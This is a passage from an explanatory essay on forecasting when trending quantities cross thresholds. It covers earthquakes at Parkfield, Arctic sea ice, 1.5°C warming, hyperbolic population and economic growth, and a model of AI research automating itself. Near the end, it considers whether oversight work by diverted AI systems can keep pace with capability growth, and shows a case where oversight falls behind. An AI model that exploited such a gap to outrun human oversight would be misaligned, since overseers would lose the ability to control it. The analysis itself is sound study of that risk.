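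Giorgini and colleagues show that the waiting time for a distant threshold is close to exponentially distributed, so the expected further wait never gets shorter. The expected wait for a crossing of the 4-doubling threshold is 4,000 years, and after 4,000 years without one, it is still 4,000 years. Direct simulation will not reveal such crossings, because the simulated history would have to be longer than the wait. *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms* (2017) describes a method that copies and reruns the simulated paths that climb highest. With the same amount of computing, this method can measure waits about ten million times longer than direct simulation can.

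Mean reversion is easy to mistake for a trend when a quantity starts below its normal level. Suppose the normal level is 5 doublings above the present one and the pull toward it is 0.05 a year. The quantity now rises at 0.25 doublings a year, the same rate as the slow drift in the running example, but more slowly as the gap closes. The expected wait for a threshold 10 doublings above the present level is about 130 years, compared with 40 years if the drift stayed constant. The wait is this short only because the pull is weak and the fluctuations around the normal level are large, with a standard deviation of 3.2 doublings.

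A pull toward a normal level doesn't prevent a crossing if that level is above the threshold. *First-passage-time statistics of a Brownian particle driven by an arbitrary unidimensional potential* (2015) distinguishes thresholds below the normal level, which the process reaches even without noise, from those above it, which it can reach only with noise. A quantity that keeps returning to a steadily rising trend line will also cross every threshold, and its crossing dates will be easier to predict than those of a random walk because the effects of shocks fade.

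### Interruption

Trends also end because a war breaks out, a company fails or a government bans the activity behind them. The simplest model assumes the trend ends at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year, regardless of the path so far. The probability that it lasts at least $t$ years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$.

Grebenkov and Rupprecht (2016), in *The escape problem for mortal walkers*, study particles that can decay before they escape from a container. One of their examples is nuclear waste. If the waste stayed radioactive forever, some would eventually leak out, but in a good enough container most of it decays first.

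For a crossing at time $t$ to happen, the trend must last at least that long. Weighting each possible crossing date by the probability that the trend survives to it gives

$$P(\text{crossing first}) = \int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t} f(t)\,dt = E\left[e^{-\lambda T}\right],$$

where $f$ is the density of the crossing time without interruption. This is the Laplace transform of the crossing time, which earlier supplied its mean and variance, evaluated at the interruption rate.

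A set of exercises from the University of Texas at Austin (2009) derives the transform from a quantity that behaves like a fair bet. For Brownian motion with drift, the average of $e^{rX_t}$ is $e^{(r\mu + r^2\sigma^2/2)t}$. Choose the positive $r$ for which $r\mu + r^2\sigma^2/2 = \lambda$, which is

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{\mu^2+2\lambda\sigma^2}-\mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

The average of $e^{rX_t-\lambda t}$ then stays at its starting value of 1. Like the bankroll of a gambler in a fair game, it has the same average if we stop at the crossing. (This step needs the quantity to stay bounded until then, which it does because $X_t$ is never above $a$.) At the crossing $X_T = a$, so $1 = e^{ra}\,E[e^{-\lambda T}]$, and therefore

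$$P(\text{crossing first}) = \exp\left(-\frac{a}{\sigma^2}\left(\sqrt{\mu^2+2\lambda\sigma^2}-\mu\right)\right).$$

For the running example, the probabilities are:

| Chance per year that the trend ends | Fast drift (1 doubling a year) | Slow drift (0.25 doublings a year) | Zero drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| 1% | 91% | 69% | 24% |
| 2% | 82% | 50% | 14% |
| 5% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
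| 10% | 39% | 7% | 1% |

When the interruption rate $\lambda$ is low, the probability that an interruption prevents the crossing is about $\lambda a/\mu$, the rate times the expected wait. A rate of 1 percent a year lowers the probability of crossing by 9 percentage points for the fast drift and 31 for the slow drift. With zero drift, the expected wait is infinite, and even a rate of 0.1 percent a year prevents more than a third of crossings.

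Fluctuations raise the chance of crossing a little. If the slow quantity rose in a straight line for 40 years, its chance of reaching the threshold without being interrupted, at an interruption rate of 5 percent a year, would be $e^{-2}$, or 14 percent. With fluctuations, the chance is 22 percent because some histories cross early, which leaves less time for an interruption.

Interruption also makes the crossings that do happen look fast. Their times follow the inverse Gaussian distribution for a drift of $\sqrt{\mu^2+2\lambda\sigma^2}$, so at a 5 percent rate the slow drift produces the waiting times of a drift of 0.40. The mean wait among successful crossings is 25 years, compared with 40 without interruption. With zero drift, the mean falls from infinity to 32 years. *Search and escape of mortal random walkers* (2024) warns that such a mean covers only the fraction of paths that reach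 the target. A historian who averaged the waits of completed crossings would underestimate how long the next one will take and would miss the trends that never reached the threshold.

A trend's record provides little information about its interruption rate. If the rate is 5 percent a year, a trend has a 45 percent chance of running for 16 years without interruption, and that chance falls to 5 percent only after 60 years. Forecasters also tend to study trends that are still running, so the records they use contain no interruptions.

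The rate may also change over time. If people fear the crossing, they may leave a trend alone for decades and stop it only when it gets close to the threshold. A temporary pause, however, only delays the crossing. If pauses begin at a rate of 5 percent a year and last two years on average, the slow drift's expected wait rises from 40 years to 44.

### When a finite record supports "eventually"

A record of past growth supports the claim that a crossing will eventually happen if the following conditions also hold:

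1. A known cause sustains the drift and will keep operating until the crossing. The movement of tectonic plates, which loads a geological fault, is a cause of this sort. A run of good years is not, because the same run could come from luck, a fading drift or a recovery towards a normal level.
2. No ceiling lies below the threshold. The evidence for this has to come from physics, the size of the market or some other source outside the growth curve, at least until the quantity is close to the ceiling.
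3. The interruption rate is low relative to the expected wait. For a chance of about 90 percent that the crossing comes first, the rate must be no higher than about 1 percent a year with the fast drift and 0.25 percent with the slow one.

An ordinary record is too short to establish the last condition on its own. Ruling out higher rates with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 uninterrupted years for the fast drift and 1,200 for the slow one. A forecaster has to look instead at how often comparable trends have ended, including those that ended early.

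Doubts about the three conditions also add up. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each, with independent doubts, should be only 73 percent sure that all three hold.

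## What do forecasts of earthquakes and climate thresholds show?

When a physical process steadily pushes a quantity towards a threshold, a forecaster can be nearly sure of the direction and still be badly wrong about when the threshold will be crossed. The best-known case is at Parkfield, California, on the San Andreas fault, which separates the Pacific and North American plates. Deep down, the plates slide past each other steadily, at about 3.5 centimetres a year. Nearer the surface, a patch of the fault about 25 kilometres long stays stuck and falls behind. Every few decades the patch slips and catches up, causing an earthquake of about magnitude 6.

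Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, counted six earthquakes at Parkfield, in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The average interval was 21.9 years. This is close to the time the fault needs to build up the 60 centimetres of slip that they assigned to each earthquake, which is about 21 years at their assumed loading rate of 2.8 centimetres a year. They forecast the next earthquake for January 1988, with a 95 percent interval of 5.2 years either way, and concluded that it should happen before 1993. It happened on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the interval had ended.

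### The earthquake that did not fit

Bakun and Lindh numbered the earthquakes and fitted a straight line to their dates, leaving out the one in 1934. The other five lie within about a year and a half of the line. The 1934 earthquake came a decade before the date the line gives for it.

They had a physical reason for leaving out the 1934 earthquake. In their model, the fault always fails when stress reaches an upper limit, but a disturbance can occasionally set it off sooner. A magnitude 5 shock struck nearby 55 hours before the 1934 earthquake and may have triggered it. An early earthquake that releases the usual amount of stress leaves the fault with less than usual, so the next interval should be longer. The next interval was 32 years, and the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are almost exactly two average intervals. The model also implies that an earthquake can never be late, which the 2004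 earthquake contradicts.

Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objected that simpler explanations also fitted the record without leaving out the 1934 earthquake. Repeating the straight-line fit with all six dates, including 1934, moves the central date to 1983 and widens the 95 percent interval from about ±5 years to about ±17 years. Even the wider interval ends just before 2000.

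The straight line also assumes that earthquakes follow a fixed schedule, so that an early one does not shift the later ones. Farmer and Lafond rejected the same assumption for technology costs, where they found that shocks persist. If the timing of each earthquake instead depends on when the previous one occurred, the next is expected one average interval after the last. For Parkfield, both assumptions gave a central date of 1988, but with very different errors.

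### The Brownian passage-time model

Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg (2002), in *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes*, modeled the time between earthquakes as a first-passage time. In their model, a "load state" rises at a constant average rate with Brownian fluctuations. When it reaches a threshold, the fault ruptures, the load drops to a fixed ground level, and the process begins again. The interval between earthquakes therefore follows the inverse Gaussian distribution, which seismologists call the Brownian passage-time distribution.

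Its **aperiodicity** parameter $\alpha$ measures how irregular the intervals are and equals their standard deviation divided by their mean. An aperiodicity of zero would mean perfectly regular earthquakes.

The model gives no chance of another rupture immediately after an earthquake. The chance per year then rises to a peak near the mean interval, falls a little and levels off. Long after the last earthquake, the expected further wait is $2\alpha^2$ times the mean interval, which is half the mean for $\alpha = 0.5$. An early description of the model gives twice the mean in one place, but this contradicts its own formula. If $\alpha$ is above $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), a fault that is long overdue has a longer expected wait than one that has just ruptured.

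That early description, *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities* (Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues, 1999), also estimated $\alpha$ for 37 series of repeating earthquakes, from tiny tremors to a magnitude 9.2 shock in Alaska. The average was 0.44, but individual estimates ran from 0.11 to above 0.9. Much of this variation could be chance, because most of the series were short. Estimates from simulated series with a true value of 0.5 varied about as much, so Ellsworth and colleagues proposed 0.5 as a provisional value for all faults. With that value, 95 percent of intervals fall between 0.36 and 2.26 times the mean, or roughly 8 to 50 years at Parkfield.

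Strain on a fault builds up much more smoothly than Brownian motion, which is a natural objection to the model. Ellsworth and colleagues reasonably reply that the load state is a formal variable that also reflects changes in the fault's strength and in the stress left over from the last earthquake. But this means that nobody can measure the load state between earthquakes, so forecasters have to estimate both the mean interval and $\alpha$ from only the dates of a few crossings. In simulations by Ellsworth and colleagues, records of three to ten events were too short to estimate either parameter well.

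### What the record could support in 1985

At the start of 1985, Parkfield had been quiet for 18.5 years, and the five completed intervals between its earthquakes had an aperiodicity of 0.33. The table compares the Brownian passage-time model's results, based on what was known then, with the straight-line forecast and with a Poisson model, in which the chance of an earthquake is the same every year.

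| Model | Earthquake by spring 1993 | None before 28 September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line without 1934 | 97% | 0.1% |
| Passage-time model, $\alpha = 0.33$ | 66% | 4% |
| Passage-time model, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 52% | 15% |
| Poisson | 31% | 41% |

Under the straight-line model, the actual date was a one-in-a-thousand event. Under the passage-time model, it was late but not very surprising, and allowing for error in the mean interval would make it less surprising still. The value of 0.5 dates from 1999, so the forecast in that row was made with some hindsight, unlike the one in the row above.

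People remembered Bakun and Lindh's figure of 95 percent, but Bakun and Lindh call the significance of their 95 percent interval "extremely limited" in an endnote, because it rests on so few earthquakes. They also mention another analysis that gave a 67 percent chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. Savage (1991), in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, put the chance for 1985 to 1993 at about 60 percent, give or take 20.

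Researchers knew well how fast strain was building at Parkfield (the drift), but not how much would cause a rupture (the threshold), so measuring the strain did not give them an accurate date. In one popular model, a fault ruptures again as soon as it has recovered the slip of its last earthquake. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006) report in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* that several teams calculated from ground measurements that Parkfield had reached that point long before 2004. Stress changes from a 1983 earthquake at nearby Coalinga may have delayed the rupture, but only by up to a few years. The instruments around Parkfield also recorded no significant warning signs in the days or seconds before the rupture.

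A harsher criticism is that the regularity was never real. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue that researchers had picked the Parkfield series out of a larger record, and that an earthquake broadly like the predicted one was reasonably likely to occur by chance. They also deny that the 2004 earthquake was the predicted one arriving late, since it differed in character. A comparison by CISN, California's seismic network, describes how it ruptured from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to the three before it, and had no foreshock. By contrast, Ellsworth and colleagues consider the Poisson model firmly rejected for repeating earthquakes in general. Six intervals at one place are too few to decide between these views, especially if someone chose the place because its earthquakes looked regular.

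The 2004 Parkfield earthquake added an interval of 38 years to the record. González, Gómez and Pacheco, in *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield*, found that this raised the mean interval to 24.6 years and the aperiodicity to 0.38. The five models they fitted all give an annual chance of another earthquake of 8.5 to 10 percent around 2030. For very long waits the models differ widely, with the annual chance tending to zero in one, 13 percent in the passage-time model and 100 percent in another. The record has only six intervals, none longer than 38 years, so it provides almost no evidence about waits of a century.

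Hearn (2026), in *The next M6 Parkfield Earthquake*, counts the 2004 earthquake as the latest of its size there. With the mean and aperiodicity from González and colleagues, the passage-time model gives a median date of 2033 for the next one, with a middle 90 percent range of 2027 to 2051. That range is more than twice as long as the one published in 1985, even though the calculation treats both parameters as exact.

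### An Arctic summer without ice

Arctic sea ice shrinks every summer and reaches its minimum in September. Scientists usually call the Arctic "ice-free" when less than 1 million square kilometres of ice remain, because some ice lingers along the northern coasts long after the ice on the open ocean has melted. As the planet warms, the September minimum drifts towards that threshold.

Jahn, Kay and colleagues (2016), in *How Predictable Is the Timing of a Summer Ice-Free Arctic?*, asked how well the crossing date could be predicted with a perfect model. They used a large set of simulations that shared one climate model and the same greenhouse gas emissions. The simulations differed only in tiny changes to the starting air temperature, which weather soon amplified into different histories. Any spread in the crossing dates therefore came from the climate's internal variability.

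The first ice-free September still varied by about two decades. Replacing high emissions with medium ones added at least five years to the range. Jahn and colleagues found that the past and present extent, volume and thickness of the ice did not narrow the forecast, and neither did global temperature. The two-decade spread is the part of the forecast error that comes from future fluctuations.

The real Arctic has since shown how misleading a short record can be. In September 2012 the ice shrank to about 3.4 million square kilometres, by far the lowest on record. That year the oceanographer Peter Wadhams predicted that the summer ice would be gone by 2015 or 2016. Instead the loss slowed, and the 2012 record still stood after the summer of 2025. In *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years, Consistent With Internal Climate Variability*, England, Polvani and colleagues (2025) found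 no statistically significant decline in September ice over the previous two decades. Climate models produce pauses like this fairly often, even when warming continues.

The drift has probably not faded to zero, although the ice record alone might now suggest that it has, because the planet has kept warming and warmer summers melt more ice. The pause is good evidence of how much the ice fluctuates, and it may delay the crossing, but it is weak evidence against a crossing.

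The date also depends on which crossing the forecast refers to. Most projections describe the first September with an ice-free monthly average. In a later review, *Projections of an Ice-Free Arctic Ocean* (2024), Jahn, Holland and Kay conclude that this could come as early as the 2020s or 2030s and is likely by 2050. The first ice-free day, which could also be reported as the "first ice-free Arctic", should come about four years earlier on average, and possibly ten. Septembers should become consistently ice-free between 2035 and 2067.

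### Warming of 1.5°C

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. The agreement doesn't say how to determine when the world has crossed that threshold. In *State of the Global Climate 2024*, the World Meteorological Organization (2025) put the average for 2024 at 1.55°C above the late nineteenth century, with an uncertainty of 0.13°C. That year was probably the first calendar year above 1.5°C. The organization's estimate for 2025 was lower, at about 1.4°C.

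The same publication gives long-term warming in 2024 as 1.34 to 1.41°C, depending on the method. The year itself was hotter, partly because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures for a year or so. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimates that human activity had caused 1.36°C of warming by 2024 and was adding 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, the remaining 0.14°C would take about five years, so human-caused warming would reach 1.5°C around 2029 or 2030.

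The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a twenty-year average and dates the crossing to the middle of the first period whose average reaches the threshold. In 2021 it estimated that the crossing would come in the early 2030s in most scenarios. Under this definition, observations alone cannot confirm the crossing until the twenty years are over, about ten years after it happens.

| Definition of the crossing | Date, if warming continues at 0.27°C a decade |
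|---|---|
| First calendar year above 1.5°C | 2024 |
| Underlying trend reaches 1.5°C | about 2029 or 2030 |
| Average of the previous twenty years reaches 1.5°C | about 2039 |

All three rows describe the same warming, and the dates span fifteen years.

The first year above the line tends to come before the trend crosses it, because every year with the trend near the line brings another chance to exceed it. Consider a simple model in which the trend rises by 0.027°C a year and each year departs from it independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1°C. The median first year above the line then comes two years before the trend crosses, and the middle 90 percent of cases run from seven years before to one year after. Using observations and climate models, Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025) reached the compatible conclusion that a first year above 1.5°C most probably falls within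 the twenty-year period whose average reaches that level.

Averaging over twenty years removes most of this noise. In the simple model, the standard deviation of a twenty-year average is only 0.02°C, less than a year of warming. Real fluctuations can last several years, so the true standard deviation is somewhat larger. Single years can give earlier notice of the crossing than the average does, but they also produce false alarms, so getting a reliable date requires waiting.

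More averaging does not remove errors in the baseline. Thermometers were sparse in the nineteenth century, so the distance to the threshold is uncertain even though the threshold itself is exact. An error of 0.13°C in the estimate of warming so far would move the forecast crossing date by almost five years.

### Natural and human-made drift

At Parkfield and in the climate, knowing the mechanism makes the direction of the drift much more certain than a short record could. But it did not make it possible to predict the date to within a few years in any of these cases. For sea ice, fluctuations alone spread the possible dates over two decades, and for global temperature, the choice of definition matters about as much.

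People can't slow the Pacific plate, but they can reduce the greenhouse gas emissions that cause most of the warming, so forecasts of climate crossings depend on policy. When a threshold is close, there is little time for policy to affect the crossing. If the warming rate fell linearly from 0.27°C a decade to zero over twenty years, the trend would still rise by 0.27°C. That is enough to carry it past 1.5°C but not past 2°C, which it would reach in the late 2040s at the present rate. A warning about a distant threshold can therefore help to prevent the crossing, and a forecaster shouldn't count that as a failed forecast.

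The thresholds also differ. Nobody can observe how much stress the Parkfield fault will bear before it slips, but the time of the slip is known to the second. The 1.5°C threshold has been public since 2015, yet scientists may still disagree about which year it was crossed a decade after it happens.

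## What changes when growth speeds itself up?

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois forecast that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of past population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that one curve passed close to all of them:

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}},$$

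where $t$ is the year. The typical error was 7 percent. They put the uncertainty in the final date at 5.5 years either way, and Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a joke.

The curve differs from the trends in earlier sections because its percentage growth rate rises with population. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they increase. Von Foerster and his colleagues reasoned that because people can talk to each other and cooperate, a larger human population might be better at keeping its members alive.

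### How a quantity reaches infinity on a date

The simplest equation for growth of this kind is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = c\,x^{1+\varepsilon},$$

where $x$ is the quantity itself, not its logarithm. The growth rate is $g = c\,x^{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, every doubling of $x$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^\varepsilon$, so each doubling takes only $2^{-\varepsilon}$ times as long as the one before. With $\varepsilon = 1$, roughly the value for von Foerster's curve, a first doubling that takes a year leads to a second that takes six months and a third that takes three. Infinitely many doublings fit into two years.

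To find the date in general, follow $y = x^{-\varepsilon}$, which shrinks as $x$ grows. Differentiating gives $dy/dt = -\varepsilon c$, so $y$ falls in a straight line and reaches zero, where $x$ is infinite, after a time

$$T^* = \frac{x_0^{-\varepsilon}}{\varepsilon c} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon g_0},$$

where $x_0$ and $g_0$ are the present level and growth rate. The explosion is therefore a first passage too. On the right scale, it is a steadily falling quantity reaching a floor.

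Every finite threshold lies above the floor on that scale, so $x$ crosses all of them before $T^*$. It reaches a threshold $n$ doublings away after time $T^*(1-2^{-\varepsilon n})$. Suppose a quantity has no fluctuations and currently grows at 0.25 doublings a year, the slow drift of the running example.

| Threshold | Constant drift | Accelerating, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | Accelerating, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
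|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings away | 40 years | 34 years | 29 years |
| 40 doublings away | 160 years | 87 years | 54 years |
| 100 doublings away | 400 years | 112 years | 58 years |
| Infinity | Never | 115 years | 58 years |

With a constant drift, a threshold ten times as far away takes ten times as long to reach, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it takes twice as long. Forecasts for distant thresholds depend mainly on the exponent, which is hard to estimate. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 delays the nearest crossing in the table by five years and the explosion by 58. The same equation can therefore give a fairly reliable forecast of a nearby crossing and an unreliable explosion date.

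### When population left the curve

As the date approached in the autumn of 2026, the world's population was a little over 8 billion. The curve gives about 200 billion for the start of that year.

For about a quarter of a century after growth began to slow, anyone who checked only the number of people would have seen no sign that von Foerster's forecast was failing. Roodman dates the peak growth rate to 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and the rate has since halved. Von Foerster's curve gives only 1.7 percent for 1968, so population was then growing faster than his equation required, and it took decades of slower growth to use up that lead. In 1987 Umpleby, who kept track of the forecast, published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast and its date, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November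 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* The web article *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure from the curve to around 2000, when the curve gives 6.9 billion people and there were about 6.1 billion.

Falling birth rates are a better explanation than the one the same article gives, the missing limit on resources, because birth rates fell as people became richer. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) cites United Nations figures of 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. One leading account is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. For most of history, better technology had fed more people, who then produced more ideas. That loop broke once extra wealth stopped producing extra people, and no data from before 1958 could have shown how it would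 break.

Von Foerster and his colleagues tested their curve by asking what doomsday date earlier rulers could have predicted from the data of their own times. They calculated that Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of their date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These tests compare early fits of the equation with a later fit of the same equation. They show that the equation had described the past consistently, but they could not detect a change still to come.

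The equation would have failed even if births had not fallen. On its curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the population becomes infinite. With eighteen months left, the population would have to double in nine months, about the length of a pregnancy. When an equation predicts infinite growth by some date, a factor it leaves out must slow the growth before then. This usually happens well before the date, and in this case it happened decades before.

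### Roodman's model of the world economy

Production kept accelerating for longer than population did. Roodman therefore modeled gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and added random shocks. His equation is

$$dY_t = \left(sY_t^{1+B} + \delta Y_t\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y_t\cdot Y_t^{1+B}}\;dW_t.$$

The first term is the self-accelerating growth described above, with $B$ in place of $\varepsilon$. It represents the part of output that people reinvest in tools, skills, ideas and children. The second term represents steady decay when $\delta$ is negative, such as the loss of knowledge or the wearing out of buildings. The last term adds shocks, such as plagues and inventions, where $W_t$ is standard Brownian motion. The size of the shocks depends on $B$ as well as $\sigma$. Roodman chose that form because $Y_t^{-B}$ then follows a process with a known solution,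 and the explosion date is when that process first reaches zero.

He fitted the equation to estimates from 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people each produced about $400 a year, to 2019, when world output was $73.6 trillion in 1990 dollars. His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. With 2019 as the starting point, the fitted equation gives a median explosion year of 2047 and a probability of about $10^{-69}$ that no explosion ever happens.

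Roodman gives a 95 percent range of 16 years either side of the median explosion date, based on a standard error of 8 years. That range covers errors in estimating the equation's parameters but not future shocks, which would spread the date even if the parameters were exact. Roodman's published figures imply that these shocks alone put the middle 90 percent of explosions between about 2039 and 2059.

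Errors in the ancient data make little difference to the forecast. Roodman raised and lowered the old estimates by as much as a factor of 2.7 and got medians of 2043 and 2050. When he added data going back a million years, he got 2041 or 2060, depending on whether he used figures for every decade or every year after 1950.

The recent data are a bigger problem. Roodman predicted each observation by fitting the equation only to earlier data. The equation underestimated output during the Industrial Revolution, with 1820, 1870 and 1913 all above the 90th percentile of its predictions, and it overestimated the four latest observations, all since 1990. By the formula for $T^*$, an explosion 28 years away with $B = 0.55$ requires growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, but world output had only doubled since 2000, or 3.7 percent a year. With that growth rate and the same $B$, the explosion would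 come in the late 2060s.

Even that later date assumes that growth is still accelerating. Output per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) argues that the fall in births can explain both the long acceleration and the leading economies' steady growth over the last 150 years. Growth sped up while output could produce more people, as well as more capital and technology. A year earlier, Roodman pointed out that standard economic theory assumes steady growth without explaining it, and that past slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. This is a fair reason not to rule out another acceleration, but it does not show when one would occur.

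The probability of $10^{-69}$ assumes that the equation is right, and the chance that it omits something important is far larger. Roodman names two possible omissions. New ideas take time to spread, which rules out an actual infinity, and growth may use up natural resources. When he added resources to a version without shocks, the explosion began and then turned into a collapse. He takes this as a sign that the world economy is unstable in both directions. If growth explodes, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause, because it could do some of the work that a growing population once did.

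### Improvements that arrive at random

Li and colleagues, whose heavy tail an earlier section mentioned, study that possibility. They start from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which AI systems do the research that improves AI software. Better software then amounts to more researchers. Let $A$ be the quality of the software, $\lambda$ the returns to additional research effort and $\beta$ the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. If AI does all the research,

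$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \lambda-\beta.$$

The critical value is $r = \lambda/\beta = 1$, where the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty. Chan and colleagues' central estimates are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.39 and $r$ is about 1.39. If software initially doubles every 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 16.7 months.

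Li and colleagues replace this smooth growth with separate improvements. Each one multiplies $A$ by a fixed factor, and the wait for the next is random, with an average proportional to $A^{-\varepsilon}$. If $r$ is above 1, the average waits have a finite sum, and an explosion happens almost surely. If $r$ is 1 or less, the average waits do not shrink, so their sum is infinite and an explosion is impossible. Chance affects the date of an explosion but not whether it happens. The same is true for improvements of random size if they are independent, follow one distribution and never make the software worse.

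The critical value matters much less for a finite threshold, because $A$ reaches it after finitely many waits whatever the returns are. The figures below are for a threshold ten doublings away, where each improvement doubles $A$ and the first improvement takes 4.5 months on average.

| Returns | Explosion | Mean time to ten doublings | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon = 0.39$ | Certain | 18 months | 7 months |
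| $\varepsilon = 0$ | Impossible | 45 months | 14 months |
| $\varepsilon = -0.39$ | Impossible | 17 years | 7 years |

The crossing is certain in all three cases. Even if software cannot explode, it can still reach a given level, and may reach it soon.

The size of the improvements determines how predictable the time of the explosion is. Li and colleagues calculate the distribution of this time for $\varepsilon = 0.39$, keeping the initial growth rate the same on a logarithmic scale.

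| Each improvement raises $A$ by | Mean time to explosion | Middle 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10 percent | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100 percent | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900 percent | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

Waits average out when the total is made up of many small ones rather than a few large ones. For a given mean size of improvement, any variation in size widens the spread of possible dates.

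### Uncertainty that shrinks only with the wait

After each improvement, the process behaves as it did before, except that every later wait is shorter by the same factor. The distribution of the remaining time therefore keeps its shape and shrinks by that factor. For doubling-sized improvements and $\varepsilon = 0.39$, the mean remaining time is 4.2 times the current average doubling time, and the middle 90 percent runs from about 2.1 to 7.1 times that average. These multiples stay the same from the start until just before the explosion.

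When growth speeds itself up, the standard deviation of the crossing time therefore falls in proportion to the expected wait. The forecast becomes more precise in months as the threshold gets closer, but the time left to act on it shrinks just as fast, so relative uncertainty stays the same even for a forecaster who knows every parameter. With constant drift, as an earlier section showed, relative uncertainty grows as the threshold gets closer.

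Li and colleagues consider a response that takes twelve months to prepare and must be ready in time with 95 percent probability. Preparation has to start while the average doubling time is still at least 5.6 months, so with the 4.5 months assumed at the outset, it is already too late to reach that probability.

It may also be hard to tell that an explosion is under way. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every improvement, knows the initial rate and has to choose between steady progress and one particular rate of acceleration. Let $\ell = \varepsilon\ln(1+h)$, where $h$ is the proportional size of each improvement. This is the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. For small $\ell$, the number of improvements that the observer must see is about

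$$n^* \approx \left(12z^2\right)^{1/3}\ell^{-2/3},$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. After $n$ improvements, the logarithm of the rate has moved by $n\ell$. The evidence from each wait depends on the square of that shift, so the total grows roughly as $\ell^2n^3$.

If each improvement is 1 percent, the observer needs to see 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the explosion. If each improvement is a doubling, nine are enough, but they take 17.3 months and leave only 1.7 months on average. A real observer would not know the initial rate or see every improvement, so would need more evidence from the same kind of record.

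### When the returns are uncertain

All these results take $\varepsilon$ as known. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of $r$ with a 90 percent range from 0.73 to 2.09, which includes the critical value of 1. Li and colleagues turn this range into an illustrative prior and find a 74 percent chance that $r$ is above 1 and an explosion happens. Given an explosion, the median wait is 17 months, but 15 percent of cases take more than five years and 7 percent more than ten. These waits are calculated from the smooth equation, so their spread comes entirely from uncertainty about $r$.

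Explosions come late when returns are just above the critical value. Because $T^* = 1/(\varepsilon g_0)$, the waiting time has the same $1/t$ tail as when the drift might be close to zero, so the mean wait is infinite even among cases that explode. Among those cases, the probability that the explosion has not happened by a late time $t$ is about 8.7 months divided by $t$. When cases that never explode are included, the prior gives a 69 percent chance of an explosion within ten years.

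Li and colleagues call their numbers illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. Their model leaves out computing power and data, and no measurement corresponds directly to the size of an "idea". The model also assumes that AI already does all the research. The 69 percent would have to be lowered further to account for the chance that this assumption or the equation is wrong.

### Delays and diverted effort

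Li and colleagues also examine changes that could prevent the explosion. Assigning a constant share of the AI workforce to other tasks only delays it. With $\lambda = 1.40$, diverting half the workforce makes the wait 2.6 times as long. Preventing the explosion requires the diverted share to rise as the software improves, to at least 47 percent when the software is ten times as good as it is today and 85 percent when it is a thousand times as good.

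If the diverted systems work on overseeing the others, whether oversight keeps up with capability in the long run depends mainly on the returns to oversight research. Diverting a larger fixed share changes the outcome only in a borderline case. Even if the explosion is prevented, oversight may not keep up. Li and colleagues give an example in which capability grows only exponentially and oversight still falls ever further behind.

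A delay in putting improvements to use is enough to remove the explosion altogether. Suppose that new software contributes to research only after a fixed time $D$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\left(k\,A(t-D)\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $k$ converts software quality into research effort. During any period of length $D$, the research effort comes from software that already existed when the period began. That effort is finite, so $A$ is still finite when the period ends, and the same argument applies to the next one. Li and colleagues prove that any positive delay, however short, has this effect, and that it also rules out an explosion when improvements arrive at random.

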